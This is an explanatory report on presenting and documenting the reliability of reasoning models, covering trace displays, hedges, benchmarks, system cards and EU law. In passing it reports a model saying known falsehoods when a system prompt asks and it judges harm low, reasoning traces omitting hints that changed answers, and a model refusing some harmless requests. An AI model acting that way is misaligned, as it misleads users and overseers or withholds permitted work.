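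The outline did help people describe the reasoning. With raw text, a typical estimate of how much of the trace consisted of checking was wrong by 14.6 percentage points. With the two new displays, which both gave the figure, it was wrong by 0.3 points. On a question about medieval history, checking made up 88% of the steps. Seeing so many repeated checks made some people doubt the answer, but most felt more confident because they could follow the reasoning. All but one participant preferred a new display to the raw text.

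ReasonDiag, the third prototype, marks likely errors (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, *When the Chain Breaks*, 2026). It checks factual claims by web search and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises. Red marks show suspect sentences, and red arcs link each one to the later sentences that depend on it. In one trace about baseball, R1 first qualified a statistic with "I'm not sure" and later repeated it as an established fact. A participant found this by following the links between the steps.

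Most of ReasonDiag's marks are false alarms, however. On 13 traces checked by hand, it found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. At those rates, a trace with ten errors would get about 26 flags, 18 of them mistaken. The researchers accepted this because they considered a missed error worse than an unnecessary check. The 16 people who tried ReasonDiag rated it about 6 out of 7 for judging whether an answer was correct. The study had no comparison group, so those ratings don't establish that the marks improved anyone's judgement.

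The fourth prototype rewrites the reasoning for the person checking it. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model, write self-contained steps, each with its own goal, premises and result. Users could click to see which earlier steps a result depended on and correct one step without discarding those before it. Eighty people each checked four answers to school mathematics problems, two right and two wrong.

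| | Ordinary reasoning | Reasoning written for checking |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use, out of 7 | 5.69 | 6.09 |
| Usefulness, out of 7 | 5.43 | 5.83 |
| Answers judged correctly | 68% | 62% |
| People who recognized at least one mistake | 24 of 43 | 13 of 37 |

The improvements in the ratings are statistically significant, but the drop in correct judgements in the last row isn't, since a difference that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Accepting every answer would have produced 50% correct judgements, so neither group did very well. Length may be part of the problem, as Schröppel suggests, because the new format used about three times as many tokens. A designer who went by the ratings alone would choose the new format, although nothing in the results suggests it helps people find mistakes.

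### What should users see while they wait?

People often interpret a pause as effort. In Cox and colleagues' experiment with a "thinking" panel, 234 people rated the chatbot on a 100-point scale of understanding and trust. It averaged 71.6 with an expert-style panel and 61.7 without one. Ratings of its competence didn't differ significantly. In comments, participants described the pause as a sign that the chatbot was working on their problem, and one wrote that the processing "gave me confidence".

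The experiment doesn't show that waiting itself raises trust. The panel always stayed on screen for five seconds, and the group without a panel skipped that step, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the pause from that of the text. It also didn't measure whether people became better at recognizing good advice. The pause led some participants to expect a detailed plan after such careful "thinking," and they were disappointed by a brief, basic suggestion.

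Five seconds is also very short for a reasoning model. GPT-6 Astra can take minutes to begin an answer at max effort, while TechRadar's writer reports getting distracted after ten seconds. A timer or an estimate of the remaining time helps people decide whether to wait. The display shouldn't imply that slower answers are better, because the length of a model's reasoning is a poor guide to its quality. Adding an artificial delay to make an answer seem more considered would be misleading.

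Progress notes are more useful when they report events that the surrounding software has recorded. Users can act on "Read the order record" or "The policy search found nothing", but not on "Thinking carefully about your request". This advice is based on what can be verified from a software log, but none of these experiments compared the two kinds of note.

Some products shorten the wait by starting the answer early. OpenAI says that GPT-6 in ChatGPT may begin a response while the model is still thinking, then add more detail. Someone may act on the first lines before the model has finished, so the interface should mark the answer as incomplete and flag any later change to the text already on screen. For a decision about a refund, it would be safer to show the message only once it is finished.

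### A hedge, a number or a reason for doubt

A warning improves people's judgement only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose a hedge lowers acceptance by $d$ percentage points wherever it appears, and it appears on a share $h_w$ of the wrong answers and $h_r$ of the right ones. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers then grows by

$$d\,(h_w - h_r)$$

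If hedges are equally common on both, people accept fewer answers but are no better at telling right from wrong.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested hedges with recordings of a puzzle game in which a person who sees the target pattern tells GPT-4.1 which piece to place. The model chooses from 24 pieces, many of them similar, and the person can't see which one it picks. In the study, 210 people took that person's place and decided whether to accept each move or step in. Only about 36% of the moves were right.

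| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| The description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| The description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
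| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

The original messages were often vague and sometimes only repeated the instruction, so people had no way to notice a mistake. The description let them compare the chosen piece with the one they wanted. Adding hedges to wrong moves helped even more, about as much as letting people see the board. But the researchers needed to know the right answers to place those hedges, and a product doesn't have them.

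Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty were much less helpful. Compared with the description alone, they lowered acceptance of right moves by 18 points and of wrong moves by only 7, although neither difference was statistically significant. When one of these hedges appeared on a right move, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%.

The uncertainty signal was as much of a problem as the hedge. The model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.5 on the moves in this study, no better than chance. Steyvers and colleagues found that hedging can work with a better signal.

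Even a somewhat informative signal of doubt may not help much. Across GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a simple rule would have hedged 57 to 68% of wrong moves, but also 41 to 48% of right ones. If it hedged 60% of wrong moves and 45% of right ones, and each hedge lowered acceptance by 20 percentage points, the gap in acceptance between right and wrong moves would grow by only three points.

Badly placed hedges do more damage when a model is usually right. If people kept the acceptance rates in the table while the model was right 90% of the time, 75% of their verdicts would be correct with the description alone, but only 59% with the model's own hedges added.

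Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) report an experiment in which first-person hedges made people agree with the system less often and answer more accurately. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, cite it as evidence that hedging reduces overreliance. Poelitz and colleagues cite it as evidence that "I'm not sure" lowers acceptance without improving accuracy, which is further from what Kim's paper reports. Hedging can therefore help, but designers can't assume that it will.

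Confidence scores have a similar limitation. According to Poelitz and colleagues, Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that people accepted recommendations with high scores more often than those with low ones, but made no better decisions because they struggled with the same cases as the model. A low score can lead a reviewer to reject an answer, but the reviewer still has to find the right one.

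Explaining why the model is uncertain might give the reviewer more useful information. Warren's team had 208 people look at claims that a small Qwen model had labelled true or false. Everyone saw the model's certainty as a percentage and could open two evidence documents in the same window. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of the uncertainty that named the passages that agreed or conflicted, and a third got neither. People then chose whether to use the model's verdict or do more research.

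In all three groups, people most often named the evidence as the most useful information, whether or not the model was right or certain. This was the researchers' main finding, though they had expected explanations of uncertainty to be more useful than explanations of the verdict. People who were given an explanation used the evidence less, but turned to it when the explanation seemed incomplete or flawed. Schröppel's experiment suggests that what people find useful doesn't always improve their decisions.

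Where an interface puts the evidence probably matters too. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which people opened at least one linked source only 22 to 28% of the time. If the interface shows the relevant passage beside the answer, readers can see it without opening the source.

### One uncertain answer, shown three ways

On 3 December, a customer asks a shop to take back an unwanted kettle and writes that it arrived on 5 November. The order record shows that it arrived on 2 November. The shop accepts returns for 30 days, so the request is within the limit if the customer's date is right (28 days) but too late if the record is right (31 days). The returns assistant recommends accepting the kettle, and an employee has to approve the decision.

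| What the employee sees | Likely effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Accept the return. Confidence: 70%." | The employee knows the case is doubtful but not what to check | Zhang's experiment, where scores changed acceptance but didn't improve decisions |
| "I'm not sure, but this return is probably fine." | The employee approves fewer returns, including valid ones, unless the hedges fall mostly on mistakes | The puzzle experiment with 210 people, and Kim's more favourable result |
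| "Accept if the kettle arrived on 5 November, as the customer says. The order record gives 2 November, which is too early for a return." A link opens the courier's record. | The employee checks one date and decides | Indirect: precise descriptions helped in the puzzle experiment, and people valued evidence in the fact-checking one |

The third version is the best choice here, although none of the experiments compared all three on the same answers. It depends on detecting the conflict, which the shop's software can do by comparing the date in the message with the order record. The software should flag only facts that would change the decision. If most flags were false alarms, as with ReasonDiag, employees would probably start to ignore them.

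The shop can still use the confidence score to choose which cases go to staff, after correcting it against past decisions as described earlier. If the shop also displays the score, "69% of past decisions with this score were right" is better than the model's own 70%, because it comes from the shop's records. The customer needs neither figure. Asking whether they have proof of the delivery date would do more to settle the case.

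The shop could test the three versions by assigning each employee one at random and giving them a mix of right and wrong decisions. It should count how many of each kind employees approve, not just ask which version they like. With 100 right and 100 wrong decisions per version, the gap between the two approval rates would have a standard error of six or seven points. A test of that size could detect a difference as large as the one the precise description made in the puzzle experiment, but would probably miss a difference of five points.

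## What should the documentation tell users about reliability?

Documentation for a reasoning model should tell users which tasks the model has been tested on and at what effort level, how often its answers were right, how much they varied, and where it tends to fail. Developers' newest documents contain some of these facts but rarely put them together where users would look. EU law requires accuracy figures only for high-risk systems, and lawmakers have agreed to postpone that requirement. A general warning that AI can make mistakes is a poor substitute because the same warning appears whether an answer is right or wrong.

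### Why one accuracy figure misleads

A model that is almost always right on a single try can still be unreliable in repeated use. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 simple questions. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

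The questions come in 136 families of four. Within a family, the task stays the same but a name, the order of the clauses or a detail of the picture changes. Each model answered every question six times, without tools or a system prompt. The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each, which makes 16 right answers in a row. If a model got $c$ of its six answers to a question right, the chance that four of them picked at random are all right is

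$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

A question scores 1 if all six answers are right, 1/3 if five are and 1/15 if four are. The family's score is the product of the scores for its four questions. A model that gets one of the 24 answers wrong is right 96% of the time but scores only 33% for that family.

| Model | Highest effort tested | Right on a single try | Right 16 times out of 16 | Right 16 times out of 16 at low effort |
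|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Xhigh | 97.8% | 92.4% | 74.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Xhigh | 97.3% | 86.9% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Xhigh | 96.8% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Xhigh | 96.8% | 83.4% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 95.6% | 80.5% | 63.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Max | 93.4% | 73.7% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | 91.2% | 63.0% | 61.1% |

The top five models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strict score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the strict score.

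The strict score falls as the number of required successes rises, so it doesn't mean that 14% of the top models' answers were wrong. A test with 100 runs would have produced even lower scores. Documentation that reports such a score therefore has to give the number of runs.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show whether a model repeats the same mistakes. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread evenly over all the questions, it would answer a question correctly 16 times in a row only about 70% of the time ($0.978^{16}$). It does much better because its errors fall on a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. Giving it four tries instead of one raised its chance of at least one right answer only from 97.8% to 97.9%. The same change raised the chance for GPT-6 Luna, a small model, from 74.8% to 85.4%. Running a request twice will therefore expose many of Luna's mistakes on such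 questions but almost none of Astra's.

Small changes to a question can also make a model fail. Among the 12 best models, in 61 to 85% of the four-question families with any failure, the model failed on only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. A successful demonstration is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a model will handle another request, even one that looks nearly identical.

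These results exaggerate how often the models fail on everyday questions. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of a group of slightly older models had failed. They also dropped any family of questions if fewer than three of four people could solve the original. On the original questions that remained, people working without a calculator were right 90.8% of the time, so the top models did better than one unaided person on a single try. The order of the models is also uncertain, because the scores for second to fifth place lie within seven points of one another and their 95% intervals extend five or six points on either side.

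### What more thinking can't fix

The documentation should give the effort level next to every score, because the effect of effort differs between models and between tasks. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort increased its strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual questions. Gemini 4 Neon used about 12 times as many thinking tokens at xhigh effort as at low, with no measurable benefit overall.

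OpenAI advises starting GPT-6.2 Astra at medium effort, but Kelly and colleagues didn't report results for that setting. The strict score at medium probably lies between 74.3% and 92.4%, a range too wide to be of much use. Medium is also the default for Claude Opus 5.5, but its results at low and max are so close that the missing medium result hardly matters.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects. A tool that lets the model zoom in may help more than extra effort. Anthropic reports that a cropping tool consistently improved Claude's results on image tests, though it gives no figures and recommends the tool in a passage about Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

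The documentation needs a list of the tasks a model is weak at, because users can't work these out from what they find difficult themselves or from the model's successes on other tasks. People did best on the visual questions and worst on those about mathematics and algorithms, while the models did the reverse. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, but the same model's strict score for visual questions on *Humanity's First Exam* was 62.4%.

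### What do developers publish now?

The main document is usually a system card, a report on a model's tests, behaviour and risks that the developer publishes with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Most of it covers dangerous capabilities, misuse, alignment and benchmark results. The part on factual hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) takes up about one page.

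Anthropic reports effort levels with its results. Two days after publishing its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5, it corrected the level at which the model had done best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business, from max to high. A developer who copied the original setting would have used a higher level than the one that produced the best result. The correction appears in a dated list of changes at the front of the card, which every document of this kind should have.

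Independent testers can be more explicit about settings than developers are. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* includes an entry whose full name specifies adaptive reasoning, max effort and default fallback, which means another model may answer when safety checks stop the first. Readers can therefore tell that the score of 58 isn't for the model's default setting. The page also gives the version of the index and the $8,708 it cost to run.

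Documents report variation between runs less clearly. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's election integrity results as slightly lower than those of Opus 5 but within the margin of error. This helps readers compare the two models, but a margin of error normally describes the uncertainty in an average score. A model can have a very precise average and still give the same person different answers to the same question on different days.

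DeepSeek's notes for R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, have a similar gap. They give the temperature, the maximum response length and, for tests that needed sampling, the number of responses to each question (64), which is enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. Averaging 64 responses produces a stable score, but it doesn't show how many questions the model answered inconsistently.

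Calibration gets even less space. The contents of the Fable 5.1 card list four topics under honesty and hallucinations, and calibration isn't one of them. For the newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's description of an exercise with expert teams. It found the model highly capable of supporting literature reviews but poorly calibrated about novelty, with a tendency to overestimate how new a minor variation on existing work was. Knowing this, a researcher can search for earlier work before believing that an idea is original, but the finding doesn't help anyone interpret an answer given at 90% confidence.

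Abstention is better documented, and it shows why users need error and abstention rates as well as accuracy. Anthropic reports that on factual questions without search, Mythos 5.1 declines less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower, but the difference is within the error bars. Suppose an older model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 15 wrong and declines 25, while a newer one gets 66 right and 22 wrong and declines 12. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives 45 for the older model and 44 for the newer one. If a wrong answer counts three times as much as a right one, however, the older model scores 15 and the newer one 0.

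In 2025, OpenAI published the shares of right, wrong and declined answers for two small models. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A table showing only accuracy would have ranked o4-mini first. Safety refusals and answers cut off by a token limit also need their own figures, since neither is a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the harmless requests in *Humanity's First Exam*, and counting those refusals as right would raise its strict score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

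Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro listed hallucinations and occasional slowness as known limitations but gave no rate for either. *Humanity's First Exam*, a later paper by Google researchers, reports far more useful figures for Gemini 4, with results by task, effort level and number of runs. Developers can produce such tables, but they tend to publish them in research papers, where customers are unlikely to look.

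The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard from researchers at Stanford and other universities, suggests that disclosure in general has become worse. In its December 2025 edition, companies averaged about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers changed both the criteria and the set of companies, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. The index measures how much a company discloses about matters such as training data, computing power and use, so a high score doesn't mean that a company's models are more accurate.

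### Two ways to describe a limitation

The "Limitations" section of OpenAI's GPT-6 guide has two entries. One lists the models that don't accept the effort setting "none", and the other lists the fast modes that can't keep data processing within the EU. The section gives no error rates, measure of variation or tasks on which the models do badly.

This guide is for developers moving to a new model, so covering settings is reasonable. It also describes some behavioural weaknesses, such as GPT-6 Astra's tendency to reuse phrases across sessions, but lists them under prompting advice. A developer who reads only the "Limitations" section will miss them and could easily conclude that the model's only notable limitations are a few unsupported options.

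Anthropic's general prompting guide takes a more useful approach to one risk, the dose of an over-the-counter medicine for a child. Anthropic tells developers whose users might ask about doses to add a block of text to their system prompt, exactly as written. The text has Claude take the dose from the product's label and not from memory. There are four versions for different models. Each covers the following steps, though the wording and some of the conditions differ:

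1. If Claude knows neither the child's age nor weight, it asks for both.
2. If it can search the web, it finds the product's label and compares it with an official copy.
3. It gives the dose that the label states for that child, along with any instruction to ask a doctor.
4. If it can't find the label, it gives no figure and refers the person to a pharmacist or doctor, or in some versions to the dosing chart on the packet.

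Two of the versions also forbid Claude to calculate a dose from the child's weight. The stated reason is that a small error can seriously harm an infant or toddler. Anthropic also says that the remedy slows the answer and adds the cost of the searches.

This is much closer to what a user needs, because it identifies the task, the people at risk, a trustworthy source and what to do when that source isn't available. But Anthropic only implies the weakness and doesn't report how often Claude gives a wrong dose, with or without the added text, so a developer can't tell how many mistakes the text prevents. The advice also appears near the end of a long guide for developers, so a parent who uses someone else's app depends on the app's developer having read it.

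Adding a count could improve both approaches. An entry might read, "In 300 questions about children's medicines, asked at medium effort without search, 12 answers gave a dose that differed from the label. With search and the text below, one answer did." These figures are invented, but a developer could produce real ones within days to show how serious the problem is and how well the remedy works.

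Anthropic's prompting guide for Claude Fable 5.2 starts from problems the developer observes, such as a coding agent that repeats existing code instead of merging it, and links each one to advice. The same structure would suit a list of limitations, because people usually come to documentation with a symptom and rarely know which technical term to look up.

Some limitations matter most to people who never see the prompt. According to Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, the model is more willing than recent Claude models to follow a system prompt that asks it to say something it knows is false, if it judges the harm to be low. Customers can't inspect the system prompt of a shop's chatbot, so only the shop can rule this out. Anthropic also warns that output quality varies by language. A company that serves customers in Polish but tests only in English should say so or, preferably, test in Polish.

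### What does the law require?

The EU's AI Act contains several duties to inform, which protect different people. Only the duty for high-risk systems, such as AI used to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness, explicitly requires accuracy figures.

| Duty | Who receives the information | What it must cover | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about general-purpose models | Companies that build the model into their own products | Capabilities and limitations, intended tasks, input and output formats, technical requirements, training data | In force since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. |
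| Transparency chapter of the code of practice for general-purpose models | The same companies and, on request, the authorities | A standard documentation form, which the developer must keep up to date | Voluntary, available since July 2025 |
| Instructions for use of high-risk systems | The organisation that uses the system | Expected accuracy and how the provider measured it, known circumstances that affect it, and human oversight | Originally due on 2 August 2026. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone it. |
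| Notice that a person is dealing with AI | People who talk to the system | Only the fact that it is an AI system, unless this is obvious | In force since 2 August 2026 |

The duty to inform other companies already applies to new models such as GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, because their developers released them after August 2025. Developers must give those companies enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. But the Act's list of minimum contents doesn't include an error rate, calibration or variation between runs, so a developer could complete every item without revealing how often the model is wrong. Models with open weights and a free licence are exempt from this duty unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

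The code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed, makes this duty more concrete. Signatories fill in a form that marks which items go to other companies and which go only to the authorities, and they normally have to answer a justified request for further information within 14 days. The form has no field for error rates either, but a company that builds on a model could request the model's accuracy at the default effort level for its kind of task. The developer may reply that it hasn't measured this.

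The rules for high-risk systems come closest to what users need. A provider has to state the accuracy its customers can expect and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it, which for a reasoning model surely include the effort level. Under the timetable negotiators agreed in May 2026, these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate. The dates have moved once, so a provider should check the current text of the Act for its own category.

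Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threat of fines gives developers a strong reason to complete the required documents, but not to add error rates that aren't required. Anthropic's compliance framework for the EU code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act deals with systemic risks, according to the Fable 5.1 card, and everyday accuracy is a separate issue.

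A shop with a returns assistant therefore has to make sure customers know they are dealing with AI, but it doesn't have to publish how often the assistant is wrong. If the shop used the same model to rank job applicants, the system would count as high-risk, and the provider would eventually have to supply accuracy figures. For most products, the disclosures required by law give users almost no information about reliability.

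### Do warnings and labels change what people do?

A line such as "AI can make mistakes" under every answer can make people more cautious, but it can't show them which answers to doubt. Like the hedges in the previous section, it would have to appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones to do that.

Experimental evidence fits this reasoning. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson had 400 people answer law school admission questions or estimate quantities from pictures, first alone and then with a language model's advice. Some people saw a disclaimer about relying on the model, and others saw highlighted uncertainty or advice that left the answer implicit. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on the model. The experiment took place in a single session, so it didn't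 test how people respond after seeing the same disclaimer many times, though the effect seems unlikely to grow.

Doubt expressed in the answer itself might be more informative. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they got wrong, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers didn't count how often the models did this when they were right, so Claude's doubts could be a useful sign of error or just a habit. Nobody should advertise them as a safety feature until someone has counted those cases too.

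Short labels with specific facts have worked better, at least in medicine. In 2009 Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch tested a "drug facts box", a one-page table that shows how many people a drug helped and harmed in trials. People saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs with either the box or the usual small print. When asked which drug they would take, 68% of those with the box chose the more effective one, compared with 31% of the others.

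The box gave people numbers directly relevant to a choice they had to make. A label for an AI product should do the same, so it should include "right on 11 of 30 late claims" but not a score on a general benchmark. The comparison is limited because a model, unlike a drug, can change suddenly after it is tested, and because people in the experiment were choosing between two products, not judging hundreds of separate answers. Employees can use the label to decide which kinds of answer to check, but they still have to check those answers themselves.

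### A one-page note for an invented product

The following note is for employees who approve the decisions of a shop's returns assistant. The product and figures are invented. In a real note, the figures would come from the shop's own test on past messages, as described in the section on effort.

> **Returns assistant: what staff should know**
>
> The returns assistant recommends whether to accept, refuse or refer a return, based on the customer's message, the order record and the returns policy. You should not use it to judge damage from photographs. We tested version 3 on 2 December 2026, using GPT-6.2 Sol at medium effort with the current prompt and policy search. We ran it five times on each of 200 past messages in English, and it was right 76% of the time (likely range 70 to 82%). It was right all five times on 136 messages, wrong all five times on 40, and changed its answer on 24. It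 is weakest on late claims for faulty goods, where it was right all five times on only 11 of 30 messages. When it states a confidence of 95% or more, it is right about four times out of five. The "reasoning" panel shows a shortened version of the model's notes, which can leave out the thing that decided the recommendation. Before you approve a recommendation, you should compare the delivery date with the order record, read the policy rule it names, and look at the item or photograph yourself. These figures no longer apply if we change the model, the effort level, the prompt or the returns policy.

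Each line has a reason behind it.

| Line | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Use it for | Kelly and colleagues found that models struggle with visual tasks that people find easy, so staff wouldn't expect this weakness |
| How we tested it | Moving from low to xhigh effort raised GPT-6.2 Sol's strict score from 68.7% to 86.9% |
| How often it was right | Models with similar accuracy on a single try differed widely when they had to be right every time |
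| Where it is weakest | Models are most overconfident on hard questions, and an average conceals this |
| Its confidence | Across 11 models from 2025 or earlier, average confidence was 88% and accuracy 79% |
| The "reasoning" panel | Even full reasoning traces failed to acknowledge about 30% of the hints that had changed an answer |
| Before you approve | In the puzzle experiment, a precise fact to compare cut acceptance of wrong moves from 78% to 57% |
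| Version and date | Anthropic's default effort fell from high to medium between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 |

The three counts under "How often it was right" are more useful than the 76% alone. A second run can expose some of the 24 inconsistent cases but none of the 40 that the assistant always gets wrong, so the note names three outside checks. The range accounts only for chance in the selection of the 200 messages. If customers start sending different kinds of requests, such as more returns after Christmas, the true figure could fall outside it.

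An accuracy of 76% also makes it obvious that the assistant shouldn't decide returns alone. If a shop replaced this figure with the model's much better result on a public benchmark, the documentation would be accurate but badly misleading, because the benchmark contains none of the shop's policies and may use a different effort level.

The note leaves out the price, the size of the model and the general statement that AI can make mistakes, because none of these would change what an employee does next. Customers need a different, even shorter text. It should say that an AI system prepares the decision and an employee approves it, and explain how to ask for a review.

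The evidence for the individual lines is stronger than the evidence for the note as a whole, which nobody has tested. The shop could test the note as it would the three displays in the previous section, by giving it to a random half of the staff. If both halves approve the same share of wrong recommendations, the note isn't working, and the shop could next try moving the line about late claims to the screen where employees approve them.
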